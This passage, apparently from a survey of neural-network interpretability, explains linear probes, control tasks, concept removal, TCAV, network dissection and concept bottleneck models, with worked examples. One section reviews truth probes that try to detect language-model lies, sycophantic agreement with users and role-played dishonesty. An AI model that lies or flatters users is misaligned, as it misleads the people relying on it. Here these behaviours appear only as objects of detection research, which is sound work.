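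These results support the second reading only in part. Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate link between performance and understandability. The label-trained network also learned its features, so learning itself can't be the cause. The study used only ImageNet pictures, which may have favoured a network trained to recognise categories. All the scores are well above chance, so the features do mean something to people. Still, Colin and colleagues found no sign that vision networks become easier to understand simply by getting better.

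The two readings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A modern system can find a picture of a lizard without a hand-made layer of concepts. But to explain why a network put the lizard next to a fruit, somebody still has to connect the network's numbers with words such as "green" or "leafy background", and then check that the network uses what those words describe.

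## When a probe finds a concept, what has it shown?

Training a probe on a network's activations is one of the simplest ways to connect them with a word such as "leafy". If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the concept in those examples. But that information may come from a proxy cue, and the network may not use it. Researchers have developed separate tests for each possibility.

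### From activations to a probe

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes by training linear classifiers on the activations of two image networks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a set of examples through the network and save the activations from one layer.
2. Label each example according to whether it shows the concept.
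3. Find the weights that best predict the labels from the activations.
4. Test the weights on labelled examples held back from training.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, give the usual formula for the third step. The probe's score for example $i$ is $s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$, where $h_i$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means "present". If the label $y_i$ is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, training on $N$ examples looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

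$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)+c\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

With an activation of (3, 1), weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −2, the score is 0.6. This adds 0.44 to the sum if the concept is present and 1.04 if it is absent. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum, which makes wrong scores rarer and smaller. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the data. The researcher sets the strength of this penalty through $c$.

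Training a probe resembles relevance feedback, since both fit weights to labelled examples. This comparison is an inference, but one image search system used both methods. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* describes the system, in which a neural network turned each image of human tissue into 128 numbers. Pathologists could mark good search results, and the system averaged the vectors of those images to make a new query. They could also move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands", which shifted the query along a concept vector made from example images. The system then searched again for the nearest images. In two evaluations, pathologists found more useful images with these tools and trusted the system more, and their diagnoses were no less accurate.

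A probe usually has two advantages over the old feedback algorithms. The activations it works on are learned, so they can contain information about stripes or faces that no colour histogram records. A researcher can also often collect thousands of labels, while someone searching for a picture might give 20. But a network layer may produce thousands of numbers per example, enough that a probe can fit meaningless labels.

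### How easily a linear rule fits

Theo Pavlidis, who had experience with programs that read printed text, began looking in 2005 for image search tools that could find photographs of a dog that had died. Only three published systems could be tried online, and all three gave poor results, although the papers describing them looked impressive. In *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval*, Pavlidis (2008) attributed much of this discrepancy to researchers using too many features for the number of pictures they had.

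The argument rests on a count. Take $n$ examples with $d$ features each, in general position, which for points on a page means that no three lie on one line. There are $2^n$ ways to divide the examples into two labelled groups. A linear rule can separate exactly

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

of them. With two features and six examples, that is 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 possible labellings. The share is always one half when $n = 2(d+1)$. If somebody labels that many pictures by tossing a coin, there is a 50% chance that a linear rule will fit every label.

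For a network layer of width 4,096, a linear rule can fit any labelling of 4,097 or fewer examples, and half of all possible labellings of 8,194. The share drops abruptly around that halfway point, from nearly every labelling of 7,800 examples to about six in a million labellings of 8,600. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence for a concept unless there are many more examples than features. Pavlidis cites a customary rule of five to ten times as many examples per class as features, which would be roughly 20,000 to 41,000 per class for this layer.

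Probing studies often use so few examples that a linear rule could fit any labelling of them, but a held-out test can make up for this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, mostly with about 1,200 statements of each type and activations of 8,192 numbers. The probes also separated true from false almost perfectly in statements held back from training. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would score more than 60% on 200 new examples only about once in 500 tries.

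Held-out tests are less useful against Pavlidis's other objection, that different things can produce the same features. Suppose a text search engine uses only the first three letters of each word. "App" will find "apple", but also "application" and "apparel". In a collection of articles about food, this will work well, even on articles the designer has never seen. The error appears only when the collection changes, as it did for the concept detectors trained on one broadcaster's news.

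A held-out test also becomes weaker if researchers keep adjusting their method until the method passes. Pavlidis suspected that retrieval researchers did this when they came across awkward pictures while preparing a paper. Probe researchers who try every layer and report the best one run a similar risk, unless they keep a further set of examples for the final test.

### Control tasks

A probe can pass even a held-out test by memorising, if the same items appear in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this with words in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from 45 options, using the vector that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence.

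Hewitt and Liang then created a control task by randomly assigning a part of speech to every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results, in percent, for sentences not used in training.

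| Type of probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any labelling of words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

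Later papers disputed how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper pointed the other way. The paper questions whether success with random labels must come from the probe alone, since activations that identify each word make such labels easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations.

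Researchers still use control tasks, and have adapted them to test for particular proxy cues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation taken from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position.

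The paper measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The real probes scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position. Such a control can only test for cues that researchers have thought of.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. A probe that detects orange discs would do well on a set of sunset pictures and badly on random labels for the same pictures, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks can reveal memorisation, but a probe can use a proxy cue without memorising anything, because the cue is a real regularity in the data.

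### Removing what the probe found

A probe can detect the right concept without showing that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the activations and measuring how the network's answers changed.

Removing one direction is simple arithmetic. For a direction $w$ of length one, subtract from each activation $h$ the part that lies along it:

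$$h' = h - (w^{\top}h)\,w.$$

An activation of (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.6 times that direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along it. A concept usually affects several directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

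They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages. Before they removed any directions, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76 | 12 | 7 |
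| Part of speech, 45 types | 90 | 56 | 12 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92 | 90 | 62 |
| Type of named entity | 94 | 93 | 83 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 94 | 94 |
| End of a phrase | 83 | 94 | 94 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify the start and end of phrases quite well from BERT's activations, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be easy to read from activations at a point where the network doesn't need it. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

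The first row shows a weakness in the method. Removing grammatical relations required removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two. They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes the directions between each class's average activation and the average of the rest, and LEACE removes all linear information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible.

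For the 45 parts of speech, mean projection removed 45 directions, while the older method, applied repeatedly, had removed 765. BERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 65%, but stayed at 94% when 45 random directions were removed instead. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, though the effect is smaller than it had seemed. The older result for phrase boundaries is less vulnerable to the criticism that the method removed too much, because doing so would have exaggerated any damage, and there was none.

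Removal can also give a different answer from probing about where a network uses a property. In *LEACE* (2023), removing part-of-speech information from BERT had the largest effect at layer 11, while linear probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers. If removal has no effect, later layers might still use the property in a nonlinear form, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can find.

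Damage to the network's performance after a property is removed also doesn't prove that the property has the right name. If a direction labelled "sunset" actually tracks orange discs, removing it may change the network's answers because the network uses orange discs. Elazar and colleagues partially checked for this by removing a property, supplying the correct labels separately, retraining the later layers and measuring whether accuracy recovered. It recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 74%, so the removal must have taken out other useful information as well.

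### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues use a probe's direction to calculate how the network's answer would change if an activation moved slightly towards the concept. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), does not remove the concept.

To test whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra", a researcher starts with the concept vector for stripes, the perpendicular to the boundary between striped and random pictures. Call it $v$, and scale it to length one. Let $f(x)$ be the activation for picture $x$, and let $h(f(x))$ be the score for "zebra" that the later layers compute from it. The network's sensitivity to stripes for that picture is the directional derivative

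$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x))\cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how much the zebra score rises for a small increase in each number of the activation. If it is (0.5, −0.2) for some picture and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity:

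$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}.$$

If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.90. The score would still be 0.90 if all 90 sensitivities were tiny, because it depends only on their signs.

Even a vector made from random pictures has a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues train the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and test statistically whether the scores differ from 0.5. Later versions compare the concept's scores with those of vectors made from random pictures. Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dog sleds. They also built a dataset for which the right answer was approximately known, and the TCAV scores followed it closely.

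Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) goes further than an ordinary probe because it uses a gradient from the network's later layers. It also lets people test a concept that isn't among the network's labels, sometimes with only 30 example pictures. But its statistical test can't show that a vector represents the concept it's named after. Each of the 500 runs uses different random pictures but the same examples of the concept. If every striped example also happens to be a shirt, all 500 vectors may partly represent shirts, and their scores will still be consistent.

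### When concept vectors mislead

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors using simple computer-generated pictures in which they controlled how shapes, colours and textures occurred together. In one set, triangles were the only red shapes. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, for which colour was irrelevant, and it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained one. TCAV still gave "red" a high score. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in partly the same direction, so the score for "red" included some of the network's sensitivity to triangles.

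The choice of layer can also change the result. In the same study, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both. In a standard ImageNet network, the layers split evenly between positive and negative for only 2% of class-concept pairs and disagreed substantially for 14%.

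Concept vectors can depend on position too. Training on pictures with stripes only on the left can produce a vector for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately used such vectors to show that a network responded differently to the same pattern in different places. If someone wanted a vector for stripes in general, having stripes only on the left would be a fault in the training examples.

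Nicolson and colleagues' most instructive case concerns melanoma, a skin cancer. An earlier study had used concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis, but its data weren't public, so they trained a similar network on another collection of skin pictures. They used 70 pictures per concept to make vectors for medical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and for irrelevant features, such as a ruler or dark corners in the photograph.

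Classifiers trained to distinguish each medical concept from random pictures were only 50% to 65% accurate on test pictures, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the random pictures were replaced with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The classifiers for the irrelevant features reached 80% to 90%.

Nicolson and colleagues found that medical concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. The vector for regular blood vessels was positively related to only one other vector, the one for irregular blood vessels. The TCAV scores for the medical concepts had still looked convincing, because many agreed across layers and irregular features made "malignant" more likely, as a doctor would expect.

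They think this happened because both had been compared with the same pictures without visible blood vessels. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first number in an activation records whether blood vessels are visible and the second whether they are regular. Pictures without blood vessels average (0, 0), pictures with regular ones (5, 1) and pictures with irregular ones (5, −1). The directions from the first group to the other two have a cosine similarity of 24/26, or 0.92, so both mostly represent "has visible blood vessels". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support a meaningful TCAV score, even though the scores had matched medical expectations.

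The ruler seemed to make "malignant" more likely at one layer and less likely at another. The classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either.

Nicolson and colleagues still recommend concept vectors, provided that researchers test several layers and check that the similarities between related concepts make sense. There is also evidence that the vectors can capture something stable. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) compared three object detection networks with different architectures, using concepts such as "head", "legs" and "torso", and found similar concepts at similar relative depths in all three. They also combined the activations from all parts of a picture before training the vectors, which removes most of the dependence on position.

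### Do probes for truth work on new data?

Many recent probing studies deal with truth in language models. A reliable probe for truth could help detect lies and mistakes, but truth is a more abstract concept than stripes, and a probe can easily find a proxy cue for it in a set of example sentences. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that early probes worked on plain statements but failed on statements containing "not", which led Marks and Tegmark to suspect that such probes were finding "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

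*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an example of this failure. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on simple factual statements was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. The probe may have learned whether the things in a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well, so the problem was partly the choice of layer.

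Good results on a new subject may not show that a probe has found the concept either. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to separate a small language model's lies from its honest answers about geography. In the best layers, the probe also separated them perfectly in science and history. However, the paper warns that the probe may have learned a difference in surface structure between the lies and the honest answers. The experiment couldn't rule this out because it used only 12 facts per subject and the answers were similar in all three.

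Azizian and colleagues tested transfer across seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Their probes predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, a slightly different task from judging whether a given statement is true. The probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between dissimilar tasks. Probes trained on six of the sets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

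For most pairs of tasks, the probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The paper calls such directions nearly orthogonal, which is too strong for the higher values. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Some of the probes' directions were therefore quite similar, though often not similar enough for the probes to be useful on each other's tasks.

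Ying and colleagues found much better transfer across five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two other kinds of dishonesty. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the model was told to play a dishonest person. True statements then went against what the user expected, so Ying and colleagues counted them as lies.

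In the second test, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would rank every pair of statements the wrong way round and have an AUROC of 0, while one that perfectly tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would have an AUROC of 1. The probes did neither. A researcher has to decide which of these "truthful" should mean, much as a retrieval system has to determine which interpretation of a picture the user wants in a given situation.

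When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, it worked on all of them. They take this as evidence that the model has a general truth direction as well as narrower ones, and that training on one kind of data often fails to find it. Azizian and colleagues' results suggest another interpretation. They found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as one made by adding up the seven separate probes. If seven directions are nearly independent, their sum can work on every task without representing anything the tasks share. Ying and colleagues also think their general direction could be a combination of narrower ones.

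They tested what the directions do by adding them to a smaller model's activations while it answered factual questions. On average, the narrow directions slightly improved the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, and the general direction slightly worsened it. The effects were small, and the questions suited the narrow directions, most of which came from factual data. Still, the direction that best detected truth across many kinds of data wasn't the best for changing the model's answers.

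Ying and colleagues could also predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. For probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, and test activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they computed

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Like MindReader's distance between pictures, it takes into account how measurements vary together. It also equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its close relationship with transfer is unsurprising. If $w_B$ works well on that data, another probe whose scores rise and fall with those of $w_B$ will work well too. But computing the measure requires a probe trained on the new kind of data, which nobody will have for an unforeseen kind of lie.

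Some changes to the data harm probes less than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions failed with negation and with questions from a different collection, but mostly still worked when the same content was written in a different style. A researcher can't tell from accuracy on the original data which changes will matter, so each one needs its own test.

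### Why researchers still use probes

Despite these problems, probes take little compute. Once the activations are saved, training a linear probe is an ordinary regression that doesn't require retraining the network. An even simpler method takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark found that this difference could match a trained classifier, according to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. Azizian and colleagues tried more complicated probes on mixtures of tasks and found them no better than adding up the simple ones. Any more elaborate method, including sparse autoencoders, should therefore have to outperform a linear probe on the same task.

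Probes also make definite predictions that can be wrong. A probe gives every new sentence a score, and researchers discovered the problem with negation by comparing those scores with the right answers. A plausible description of what a layer does, without numbers, would have been much harder to refute.

How much evidence is needed depends on what the probe is for. Someone who only wants to detect lies doesn't need the network to use the direction the probe finds, as long as the probe works under the conditions where it will be used. For detection, Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, and warn that the probe may still miss a new type of deception. Someone who wants to explain the network's answers also needs evidence from an intervention, such as removing the direction.

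Even a well-tested probe may stop working when the network changes. Probes for ordinary truth detected agreement with mistaken users with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before its chatbot training. Probes trained in the same way on the chatbot version reached only 0.62. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes kept working after researchers trained one model to imitate another.

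## Can a list of concepts chosen by people explain a network?

A probe tests for one concept at a time. Other methods start with a long list of concepts and either use it to name the parts of a trained network or build it into a network before training.

These methods work best when people already know which concepts matter, as doctors do when they grade a knee X-ray. They are less reliable for discovering what a network has learned by itself. As with the detectors for television news, the concept that matters may be missing from the list, or the score for a concept may depend on something other than that concept.

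### Naming units from a list

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automatically named the individual units of image networks. Each unit applies the same small calculation at every position in a picture, producing a grid of numbers that shows where the unit responds most strongly.

To have something to compare the grids with, Bau and colleagues merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most kinds of concept, the labels mark the exact pixels that show it. The method then has four steps:

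1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's response at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and highlight the pixels above the threshold.
4. Measure how well the highlighted pixels overlap with each concept's pixels, and give the unit the name with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

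The overlap score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\text{pixels that are both highlighted and labelled } c}{\text{pixels that are highlighted, labelled } c\text{, or both}},$$

counted over the whole collection. Suppose a unit highlights 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 20,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both groups. The score is 3,000 divided by 27,000, or 0.11. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 70% of what it highlights isn't a lamp. If the two areas are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels for the unit to pass. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of named units but not how the networks compared with each other.

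There is good evidence that the names are not arbitrary. If almost any direction in activation space matched some concept, a match with a single unit would mean little. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the activations of 256 units. A rotation mixes the units but loses no information, so later layers could undo it and give the same answers. After the rotation, the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. The names also fit what the networks had to learn. For example, a network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colours.

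Raters accepted fewer names for units in early layers, especially automatic names. They looked at 15 pictures for each unit, with the strongest responses highlighted, and judged whether a name described most of them. In the last of the five layers tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. People could usually describe first-layer units, but Bau and colleagues explain that the colours and textures in Broden's list of concepts matched good descriptions of only a minority of them.

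If the list lacks the concept that triggers a unit, the method can still give the unit the nearest available name. In a network trained to recognise places, the method named one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Each entry in Broden corresponds to an English word, so "horizontal lines" was probably not available. A crosswalk has stripes, but someone who reads only the name wouldn't expect the unit to respond to a window blind. A unit in another network responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. If a list includes aeroplanes but not white ellipsoids, the method can report only the aeroplanes.

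The names people choose aren't always better than the method's. People called one unit "windows", but the method labelled it "chequered", which may be closer to what the unit computes. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden doesn't include.

### Different pictures, different names

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much such names depend on the labelled pictures. They named the units of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with each of two parts of Broden. One part had 19,733 pictures from the ADE20K collection, and the other had 10,103 from the Pascal collection. Of the 123 units they compared, 60 received very different names. The table gives the names and overlap scores for three of these units, then for one whose two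 names roughly agree.

| Unit | Name from ADE20K | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |

All these scores are above 0.04, so a researcher with only one of the collections would have no reason to doubt the name. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which counts against the explanation that a unit really responds to both pool tables and horses.

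Concept vectors had the same problem. For 32 concepts common enough to test, the vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although they detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average AUROC above 0.85.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained whole classes, by fitting a linear model that predicted the network's answer from the concepts in a picture. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when they used ADE20K, but a plaything and a road when they used Pascal. Dogs were also important for cornfields with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect such differences caused the disagreements. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, but few collections have detailed concept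 labels, so this is often impossible.

### Would a longer list help?

Dalal (2024), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, tried to name 64 units in a scene-recognition network using a far larger list, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each unit, Dalal collected the pictures that produced more than 80% of its maximum response and those that produced less than 20%. A reasoning program then looked for a class expression, a logical description built from the hierarchy's classes, that fitted the first group but not the second.

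Suppose a unit responds to poodles and greyhounds in snow but not to bulldogs indoors. No picture has the label "dog", but the hierarchy lists all three breeds as dogs, so the program could describe the unit as "dog and snow". Bau and colleagues' method would have to choose a single label.

To test the names, Dalal searched Google Images for each one and downloaded 200 pictures. A name counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit. The logical method produced 20 confirmed names. A method that used CLIP to choose from 20,000 common English words produced eight, and the language model GPT-4 produced 27. These counts don't clearly support Dalal's conclusion that the logical method was the best. Dalal also tested whether units responded more strongly to the named concept than to other pictures. Nineteen of the 20 logical names passed, as did all eight from CLIP and 25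 of the 27 from GPT-4.

The 80% rule also doesn't account for how often a unit responds to other things. A unit named "building" responded to 89% of pictures of buildings, but also to 72% of the other pictures. "Building" was the one logical name that failed the further test. The name "cross_walk" was much more informative, since its unit responded to 89% of the matching pictures and 29% of the others.

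The hierarchy's size also helps less than it seems to, because Dalal linked it to the pictures by matching class names to the objects that people had labelled in ADE20K. The hierarchy can group labelled objects in new ways, but it can't add a pattern that nobody labelled, so a unit that responds to horizontal lines might still be named after a crosswalk.

Lee and colleagues propose also using ontologies to check the relations between a network's concepts. They complain in their review that the concepts researchers extract are "only vaguely interrelated". If a network represents heads as parts of people, for example, detecting a head should imply detecting a person. A researcher can test whether the network's concept scores obey this rule, which they are less likely to do by accident than to match a single name. Such a check can also uncover unwanted relations, such as a vector for "apron"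 that is close to the one for "female".

The choice of ontology matters here, as it did in image search. Lee and colleagues note that grouping dogs and cats as pets, rather than by zoology, makes it easier to predict that they will appear with people. They also show a hierarchy, extracted from a network, that groups classes partly by their typical backgrounds. This hierarchy differs from WordNet's, but it may accurately describe how that network groups things. Imposing WordNet's hierarchy on the explanation would make it look more sensible but less faithful to the network.

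### Hard concepts and long lists

Explaining "bedroom" by the presence of a bed assumes that the network can recognise beds more easily than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the activations of a standard image network. They measured average precision, adjusted as though all concepts and classes were equally common. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for species.

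A common method explained bathrooms mainly by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and the five objects all scored lower, between 39.9% and 9.6%. The network may have recognised bathrooms from a simpler cue that appears with all five.

This comparison favours the classes, because every layer of the scene network was trained to recognise scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed activations. It therefore casts more doubt on the explanations than on the network's ability to represent these concepts.

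Long lists are also a problem for the people who read explanations. A search system can combine hundreds of detectors that nobody sees, but a person has to understand the concepts in an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed most of them explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These participants marked which concepts they could see in a picture, and a program used their marks to calculate a score for each of four classes. A comparison group saw ten example pictures per class instead. Everyone then chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

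| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column is based on the class with the highest score from people's marks. Example pictures did almost as well as the concept explanations and took less time.

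Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the network's predictions more often. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32, based mostly on these preferences. But recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, and accuracy hardly changed. The participants also had little experience of machine learning, and an engineer repairing a network might accept a longer list to get a more accurate explanation.

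### Building the list into the network

A concept bottleneck model has its names from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns a picture $x$ into a score for each named concept, and $f$ computes the answer $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone. Unlike with a probe, everything that affects the answer has to pass through the concept scores.

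Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error in the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

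Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The original attribute labels were unreliable, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave all crows that label. The table gives the error rates. For the standard network, which learned only the species, the last column shows how well a probe could recover the attributes.

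| Model | Species wrong | Attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues found attributes from the same bird collection very hard to learn. The bottleneck results used a different measure and labels made more regular by majority vote, but they suggest that a concept can become much easier to recognise if the whole network is trained on it.

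A user can also correct a bottleneck model by hand. If the model reports a black wing and the bird's wing is red, the user changes those scores, and $f$ computes a new answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing groups of related scores with the true values, but only for parts of the bird visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but this took several corrections. In a test with knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

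Corrections can also fail. A joint model for knee X-rays, trained with little weight on the concepts, became slightly less accurate when its concept scores were corrected to the true values. The later part of the model had learned to use those scores as information about something other than the named concepts.

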